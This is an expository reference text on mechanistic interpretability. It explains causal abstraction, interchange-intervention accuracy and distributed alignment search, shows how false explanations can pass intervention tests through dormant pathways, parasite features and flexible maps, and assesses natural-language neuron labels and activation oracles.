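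They first inhibited one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" groups weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are more informative than a drop in accuracy alone, because inhibiting each group produced a different kind of error. But they don't show exactly what the Texas group represents.

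Replacing the Texas features with California features tested that. The researchers took the California features from a run of the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, where they appeared in place of the Texas features. The answer could have changed in many ways, and the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation had predicted. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this computation.

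The swap does not show that the model always reaches its answer through Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. One question also cannot distinguish an internal state that means "California" from one that only means "if asked for a capital, say Sacramento". Asking for the state's largest city after the same swap would help distinguish them. The researchers also selected this example from their successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

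### Causal abstraction

The explanation of the Dallas answer is a small algorithm with one intermediate variable, the state. Causal abstraction is a general account of when a network implements such an algorithm. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables where each variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value.

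Let L be the network and H the algorithm. L_i is the network under an intervention i, and Run(L_i) lists the values that all its variables then take. Two translations connect the models: τ turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues define it, H is an abstraction of L if

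τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. This is the commuting condition. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. Changing only the inputs is a special case, and there the condition says that the two models behave alike. Interventions on intermediate variables can separate algorithms that always give the same answers.

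In practice, researchers mostly test this with interchange interventions. They copy part of the network's state from a *source* input s into the run on a *base* input b, and do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. If F is the part of the network N that stands for the variable V of the algorithm A, the interchange-intervention accuracy is

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares a network N with an algorithm A proposed to explain it, using pairs of inputs (b, s). N runs on b with its feature F set to the value it takes on s, and A runs on b with its variable V set to the value it takes on s. IIA is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match.

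An IIA of 1 means that the explanation is faithful to causal use on every pair tested, as far as the output can show.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, not its intermediate variables. The commuting condition covers both, so *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) warns that even a perfect IIA does not establish causal abstraction in general. The paper also notes that researchers usually take the list of relevant parts as given. To check the list, they would have to intervene on the parts it omits and confirm that nothing happens.

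### A network small enough to check by hand

In the equality circuit of Geiger and colleagues, whose four inputs are each 0 or 1, call the first comparison B₁, the second B₂ and the output C, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The network they propose for it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄),

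y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ together to B₁, which is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way, and C is 1 when y is 0.

For the base (1, 1, 0, 1), the first two inputs match and the last two don't, so the algorithm gives C = 0. In the network, h is (0, 0, 0, 1), k is (0, 1, 0, 1) and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means C = 0.

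We next use the source (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first two inputs differ. Its first two hidden units are (1, 0). Copying them into the base run makes h equal to (1, 0, 0, 1) and k equal to (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0 and C is 1. The algorithm also gives C = 1, because B₁ is set to 0 from the source and equals B₂, which is still 0 from the base.

There are 16 possible inputs and so 256 pairs of base and source. This is how often different choices for the part that stands for B₁ make the right prediction across all of them:

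| Part copied from the source | IIA |
|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 100% |
| h₁ alone | 68.75% |
| the whole layer | 50% |
| nothing | 50% |

Copying the whole layer does no better than copying nothing, because it copies B₂ as well as B₁. Copying h₁ alone works whenever the source begins with (1, 0) but usually fails when it begins with (0, 1), because h₂ is then the unit that responds to the difference. An alignment map that misses half of the variable can therefore still score 69%, against a baseline here of 50% rather than zero.

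### Variables that no neuron holds

In a trained network, a variable seldom has its own separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a version of the equality task. An earlier study found no group of neurons in it that represented B₁ or B₂. The researchers found the variables only after they rotated the activation space, which means describing the same vectors along new axes.

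A toy case shows why that helps. Suppose a network holds the vector (s + t, s − t), where s is +1 or −1 and t is +3 or −3, and outputs the sign of the sum of the two entries, which equals the sign of s. A base input with s = 1 and t = −3 gives (−2, 4), and a source input with s = −1 and t = 3 gives (2, −4). Copying the source's first entry into the base vector produces (2, 4), so the output stays at +1, although replacing s should have changed it to −1. The swap fails because the first entry mixes s and t, whereas the component along the direction (1, 1) depends only on s.

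Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It learns a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and it swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

In the toy case, R has one column, (1, 1)/√2. The formula turns (−2, 4) into (−4, 2), which is the vector for s = −1, taken from the source, and t = −3, kept from the base. Training adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce the cross-entropy between the output after the swap and the output that the algorithm predicts.

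DAS searches for a subspace that makes the explanation hold, so its score is meaningful only on pairs it did not train on. What the score shows also depends on how flexible the alignment map is. A rotation is fairly restricted, whereas *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that can be any learned invertible function. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because success with a more flexible map proves less.

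### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, applied DAS to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found that the model's activations for the months form a circle, so a natural guess was that it answers by rotating around the circle. The algorithm they tested had three variables: the starting month, the number to add and the resulting month. They searched for each in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, using at most eight dimensions for months and weekdays and sixteen for hours and ordinary addition. These are the best scores at layer 18, in percent:

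| Task | Starting value | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition (a + b) | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The scores for the two inputs are measured just before the layer's MLP, and the scores for the result are measured just after it. The score for the starting month drops by about 80 points after the MLP. The model seems to combine the two inputs in the MLP, and afterwards it no longer holds the starting month in a form that can be swapped separately.

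Swaps between tasks showed that this subspace does not hold a month, despite the 85.2% for the resulting month. Feucht and colleagues copied the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8, August's number in the year. Sometimes it answered 114 instead. Counting such answers as matches, the swaps produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. In the other direction, copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

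So the state holds an ordinary sum, and later layers convert it into a month. Swaps among questions about months could not have revealed this, because a state that holds 14 and a state that holds February both lead to the answer "February". The label "resulting month" correctly described the state's effects within one task but not its role in the model. Probes found the circle at the token that names the month, but at the last token they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

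The evidence is less clear for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied states from weekday questions into addition prompts, the resulting numbers were four higher than they expected, as if Monday were 5. They adjusted their predictions for the reverse swap accordingly, but say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Their other evidence doesn't depend on this numbering. Disabling 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer-18 MLP, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and the same neurons matter for weekdays.

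### Scores below 100%

The scores for addition show how a low IIA can mislead. Llama answers 97.2% of these prompts correctly, so it plainly uses both numbers. Yet IIA is 96.6% for the result and no higher than 64% for either input. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has partly combined the inputs before the MLP, because all 28 neurons respond to a mixture of the two. No subspace would then contain one input without the other. A low IIA may therefore mean that the model uses a variable that can't be separated from others at the point tested.

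Sometimes the proposed algorithm is wrong. Muratore and Mathis report benchmark results for the same Llama model in which DAS, at its best layer, reached 91% for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question but only 65% for the carried digit in two-digit addition. Random subspaces scored 33% and 26%. The model may not carry digits as people do on paper. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that work in clusters. Each cluster computes the sum's remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10, and this method has no obvious step that computes a carry.

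An algorithm can also hold for some inputs and fail for others. The equality network is exact on 0s and 1s, but on (300, 0, 1, 0) it gives y = 1.01 and so C = 0, although both pairs differ and C should be 1. With real numbers as inputs, it makes this mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) searches for groups of inputs within which every swap comes out as predicted. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigns different algorithms to different parts of the input space, requiring each to reach a minimum IIA on its own part. An overall score of 80% might mean that one algorithm fits four-fifths of the inputs perfectly, or that it fits all of them loosely.

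A state may also share its function with other parts of the model. Muratore and Mathis used questions with letters as option labels to locate where Gemma-2-2B represents the position of the correct option, then tested digit labels. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the base answer followed the source in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had digits, it did so in fewer than half of pairs, even though the model answers digit-labeled questions correctly 95% of the time. The model evidently gets its answer partly through another mechanism when the base has digits.

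Finally, an algorithm that always gives the correct answer may describe the task rather than the model, which makes mistakes. For this reason, Feucht and colleagues trained and tested only on prompts that Llama answers correctly, which excluded about a third of the questions about months. Using school science questions, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace to reproduce the correct answers and another to reproduce the model's own probabilities for the options. On pairs where the model had answered the source question incorrectly, swapping the second subspace transferred the model's answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the first. Researchers looking for what a model represents as true, including its mistakes, should therefore not train the search on correct answers.

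### Which interventions?

An IIA is an average, so it depends on which inputs and swaps researchers draw. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes this explicit by writing such a score as

F = 1 − E[d(output of the network, output of the explanation)],

where d lies between 0 and 1 and the average runs over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For IIA, d is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't.

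The paper shows how much the choice of distribution can matter, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanation is a reduced network that keeps the 256 units whose activations vary most, out of 512 in one hidden layer. In each test, every kept unit's activation has probability p of being replaced with its activation on another image. The explanation scored 0.990 at p = 0.1 and 0.689 at p = 0.5. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how well the explanation holds under mild disturbances and the second under severe ones, so reporting only the first would not show that the explanation survives large changes.

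The number of tests sets another limit. To estimate F to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. For 95% confidence, that is 738 tests for a margin of 5 points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point. The bound is cautious, and a method that adapts to the observed variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. The simple formula also assumes that researchers fix n in advance. If they watch the score and stop when it looks good, they will tend to overstate it, and the paper provides intervals that remain valid under such monitoring.

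More tests do not help if they all resemble each other. Feucht and colleagues held out 512 pairs for each task, but they drew training and test pairs from the same prompts. Llama answers only 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, which allows at most 4,900 ordered pairs, and the search trained on 3,584. A test score of 98% therefore shows that the subspace works for new combinations of familiar questions, but not that it works for new questions. Averages also hide rare failures. An explanation that is wrong on one pair in a thousand scores 99.9%, even if that pair is the most important one. The most basic limit, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges, is that a precise estimate of the score does not establish that the explanation has the right causal structure.

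### Why causes matter as well as effects

A long tradition in philosophy holds that an internal state gets its meaning from its place in a larger system. Geiger and colleagues apply this idea to the equality circuit. Suppose the last two inputs record whether each of two faces is smiling. B₂ = 1 then means "the faces have the same expression" because B₂ is 1 when the expressions match and the rest of the circuit uses it as a signal of whether they match, not because of anything about the number 1 itself. On this view, the hidden units h₃ and h₄ have the same content as B₂ because they play the same part in the network that B₂ plays in the circuit. The argument assumes that the inputs already have a meaning. If they had recorded shapes instead, the same units with the same weights would have represented whether the shapes were the same.

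The equality network shows why we cannot identify a state's role from its effects alone. Its two pairs of hidden units affect the output in the same way, so switching either pair between "match" and "mismatch" always flips C. Suppose a researcher swaps the labels, taking h₁ and h₂ to represent "the last two inputs match" and h₃ and h₄ to represent "the first two match". An experiment that only flips a state and checks whether the output flips cannot reveal the mistake.

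An interchange intervention can test what normally sets the state, because the source run includes that computation. Steering does not test this, because the researcher sets the state by hand. Take the base (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match and C is 1, and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the last two inputs match. Under the exchanged labels, copying h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base should change nothing, since the last two inputs match in both runs. But the network's output drops to C = 0. Over all 256 base-source pairs, the exchanged labels predict the output correctly only half the time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) similarly holds that understanding requires an internal model that supports reliable predictions and is connected by stable "bridge principles" to whatever it is a model of.

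If role determines content, it is harder to say when a state is mistaken. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents those faces, but an algorithm that included the exception would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state would be playing its specified role, so it would not be mistaken. Many philosophers, like Harding, hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. To say that the network represents sameness, we may therefore have to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it has the lower IIA. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this could be justified if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it, or if the simpler algorithm predicts more.

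Geiger and colleagues put most weight on prediction. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces because she represents sameness, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. Similarly, a state that represents sameness in a network should take the right value for kinds of input that were not part of the search for it. Geiger and colleagues cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a language model will do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as quoting a price in Turkish lira when the question is whether it lies between two numbers. A more complicated map might reproduce every swap in the original data, but if it bears little relation to how the network works, we have little reason to expect it to predict anything new.

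## Can a false explanation pass an intervention test?

An interchange intervention can produce the output that an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong about how the network works. Copying part of a state from one run into another can put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. If researchers use training to find a part that produces the predicted output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), they may find one that does so only because copying it creates such a state.

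### A pathway the network never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

so its output is x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input, but it is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is zero. The second unit is dormant. Changing it would change the output, but it is 0 on every input.

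Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A researcher copies only the component along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The base activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if v carried the input. But copying either unit alone has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the first unit and the second is 0 in both runs. The patch along v works because it takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and adds half of it to the second.

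The claim "v carries the input" therefore meets, for every pair of inputs, the definition of causal use given at the start of this reference. The activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, but this does not distinguish v from the third unit, which does carry the input. Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs naturally either.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and his co-authors then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect object identification task, in which a sentence such as "When Ann and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to" repeats one of two names and the model should finish it with the other, here "Ann". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name-copying heads described earlier use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of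 heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each meant to carry the position of the repeated name. They measured how much a patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The gap averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely.

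| What the patch copies | Cut in the logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

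The MLP has 3,072 hidden entries but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Copying the whole layer, which also copies the learned direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the name-copying heads don't read that part.)

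Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction activates a pathway that is normally dormant. Their most convincing evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. GPT-2 cannot have learned to represent name positions in a random layer. They expect to find such directions in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation.

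### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part. To support this, they apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network. Removing the disconnected part of the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, while the full patch moves it to 5, so the test would reject the one unit that plainly carries the signal.

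This calculation is wrong because a patch copies the component along a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the direction, but they expect rescaling to make the result worse. But the illusory direction v also passes the corrected test. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so removing the disconnected part turns both v and the third unit into that same direction. The removal test can't distinguish them here, although it can in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 entries.

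A more basic objection is that the network can be described in more than one way. The direction v contributes x to the output, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. We could therefore say that the network computes x − x + x rather than just x, and that v carries a real copy of the input, which another direction cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the small network. In GPT-2, the description with cancellation requires strong signals inside the MLP that cancel almost exactly, which they think is unlikely but can't rule out.

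Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They point out that the logit gap can halve while behaviour hardly changes, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 starts from a much larger gap, and a 46.7% cut lowers the typical odds from 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Three components with effects of that size would together change the answer.

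They are right about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. One direction, for instance, was meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, so finding one doesn't support any interesting explanation. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

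Editing activations along the MLP direction changes GPT-2's behavior, but the evidence does not support the claim that GPT-2 uses this direction to track name positions when it runs unedited.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Another puzzling result in the table is that copying only the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful cut the logit gap by 140.7%, while copying the whole residual stream cut it by only 123.6%.

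Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each entry. To a first approximation, copying the whole activation changes the score by w·Δ, and copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

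e(d) ≈ (w·d)(Δ·d).

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. So one part exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts push the output back. In the three-unit network the formula is exact. With inputs 1 and 5, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) have effects of 4, −4 and 4, and copying everything has an effect of 4. By standard linear algebra, the largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair is

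(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2.

Here that is about 8.3, so some direction would move the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source's own output is only 5.

The training objective determines how close a learned direction comes to this maximum. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the effect of this objective at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state must have the same effect as replacing the whole input. On movie reviews, with the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS direction changed the log odds 3.0 times as much as replacing the input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error with the effect of replacing the input as its target, the learned effects were close to that target across fourteen models.

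Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most sites, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the extra effect came from the DAS patch changing what later attention heads attended to. The problem also affects published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the whole state.

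A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries a concept, but an inflated effect doesn't prove that the direction is false. Intervening on the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state, yet the direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. It is also similar to the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of about 0.78. DAS seems to have found a direction that GPT-2 uses but exaggerated its strength.

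Comparing against whole-state patching also makes sense only when the explanation predicts the source's own answer. In the equality network described earlier, the algorithm required replacing only one of the layer's two variables, so patching the right two units should work better than patching the whole layer, and it did.

### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* describes a more general method for constructing a false explanation, which doesn't require a disconnected or dormant direction. The method combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with another that steers the output. The model may use both directions, but for different purposes. An explanation based on the combination is false because the model never connects them.

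The first experiment used a deliberately absurd rule, that verbs are singular after a man and plural after a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but it can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it can make verbs agree with their subjects in number. An alignment map that joins the gender direction to the verb-number direction makes gender appear to control the verb.

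Ordinary DAS, which only rotates the activation space, could not do this consistently. When the researchers added an invertible linear map on just two coordinates after the rotation, the absurd rule showed strong effects on held-out sentences across the model's layers. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters, and that a similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

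The paper's second case is the carried digit in two-digit addition. Researchers had seriously proposed this explanation, whereas nobody would propose the gender rule. Ordinary DAS locates the carried digit poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map apparently succeeded, because swapping the "carry" state between prompts changed the tens digit as predicted.

To check this result, the researchers moved the activation around the plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Deleting the plane reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average.

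The ablation isn't decisive, because later layers may have compensated for the loss. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which the same carry signal could be joined to directions that changed the answer by amounts other than ten. That makes no sense if the plane holds a carried digit.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

In these examples the alignment maps were linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They prove that a network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

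- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that also solve the task and give the same answers as the network, but it covers all of them, however they reach those answers.

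The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. For each layer, it starts with the activations that can occur without an intervention there. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every activation a different number in each coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and with it the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. The researcher assigns one coordinate to each variable. Without an intervention, reversing the map restores the original activation and the network runs as usual.

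An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different inputs, and many of these combinations never arise otherwise. The reversed map's outputs for these new combinations can be chosen freely. Each combination determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap, so the proof maps it to an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The network then passes the intervention test because the map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

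A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the same task of identifying the indirect object, and an algorithm with one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a reversible neural network as the alignment map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because random models don't solve the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout the model's training, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000.

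Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In a small network trained on the equality task, the two comparisons were much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores in all three layers.

### Several algorithms for one network

Several explanations can pass an intervention test even when the network computes a simple linear map. Suppose a layer holds three numbers (a, b, c) and the network outputs their sum. One explanation says that the network adds a and b first, and another says that it adds b and c first. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (10, 20, 30). Replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's gives (14.5, 15.5, 3) and an output of 33, which is the source's a + b plus the base's c, as the first explanation predicts. Doing the same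 along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 24.5, 25.5) and an output of 51, as the second predicts. Both explanations predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, but both are false because the network adds all three numbers in one step.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a more general result established by Méloux and colleagues (2025): several algorithms can fit one circuit, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

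Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider concepts that each occupy a block of coordinates. They prove that researchers can re-express each block internally in any reversible way, and reorder the coordinates, without invalidating any explanation built on complete blocks. Any change that mixes blocks invalidates at least one such explanation. For example, two yes-or-no features x₁ and x₂ can be described instead by y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. The theorem doesn't settle the choice between the two orders of addition, because those explanations divide the activation differently.

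Another response is to test whether two networks work in the same way without first saying what that way is. The method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the variants can be traced to their original network from their activations. A score near 1 means they can't. The researchers tested the method on six hand-written programs that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 variants of each. The four programs based on sorting averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the two based on counting. The method could save work by showing that a large model and a small one share a mechanism, but someone still has to explain the small one. Researchers also have to know beforehand which components don't matter.

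### What the safeguards cost

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones blocks the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps scored close to perfect only late in training, around the time the model learned the task. But researchers who use only linear maps may miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't rule out the dormant direction in GPT-2 or the false carry in Llama, both of which came from linear maps. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and they compare the problem to the unresolved dispute over probes.

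Testing on new inputs takes little work, and it revealed a problem with the flexible maps. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from training, so they had learned something about particular names. But the dormant direction in GPT-2 kept its effect with new names and templates, and the gender rule worked on held-out sentences. Testing on new inputs doesn't rule out these false explanations because they depend on regularities that also hold for those inputs.

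Researchers would have seen warning signs about both the flexible maps and the MLP direction if they had compared their results with those from random networks, a check already familiar from probing. This comparison would probably miss a parasite feature, because the directions that separate inputs and steer verbs come largely from training. A high score on a random network means that the trained network's score is poor evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation false.

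In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state what must be true for an intervention to support their conclusion. Economists already do this when they make causal claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Writing down the assumption about dormant pathways for GPT-2's MLP would have given researchers an obvious reason to patch the whole layer as well.

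None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Half treated a score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what would make the score support it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

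Disclosing an assumption takes little effort, but it doesn't make the assumption true, and many assumptions are hard to test. Disclosure is also hard to enforce at present. In the second audit, the two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

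## Are sentences written from activations faithful to them?

Most of the explanations in the last two sections were algorithms, whose variables take definite values. Researchers also explain activations in ordinary English, and language models can write thousands of these explanations. English sentences are easier to read than alignment maps, but it is harder to say what would make them wrong.

### Labels for neurons

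In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how active the neuron would be on ten pieces of text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them in two ways.

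They first treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the words it describes and on no others. The neurons were active on 64% of the words that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". GPT-4's score can easily miss errors like this. If a neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" responds to 2000 but not 2001, the mistake shows up only when the sampled text contains 2001.

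The second test was an interchange intervention. If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they swapped groups of neurons with related labels. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the layers did contain groups of neurons that mattered, but mostly not the ones chosen by label.

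Vague English also makes some labels hard to test. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Its answers describe activations from one particular text, whereas a neuron's label is meant to hold for any text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, which must get the user to guess "tree" without saying it. Given that model's activations, the oracle names the aim of the game and the secret word.

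In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. The researchers insert one of the studied model's activations at each placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training data, which consists of questions and answers about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and passages in which the oracle must predict the text before or after a series of activations.

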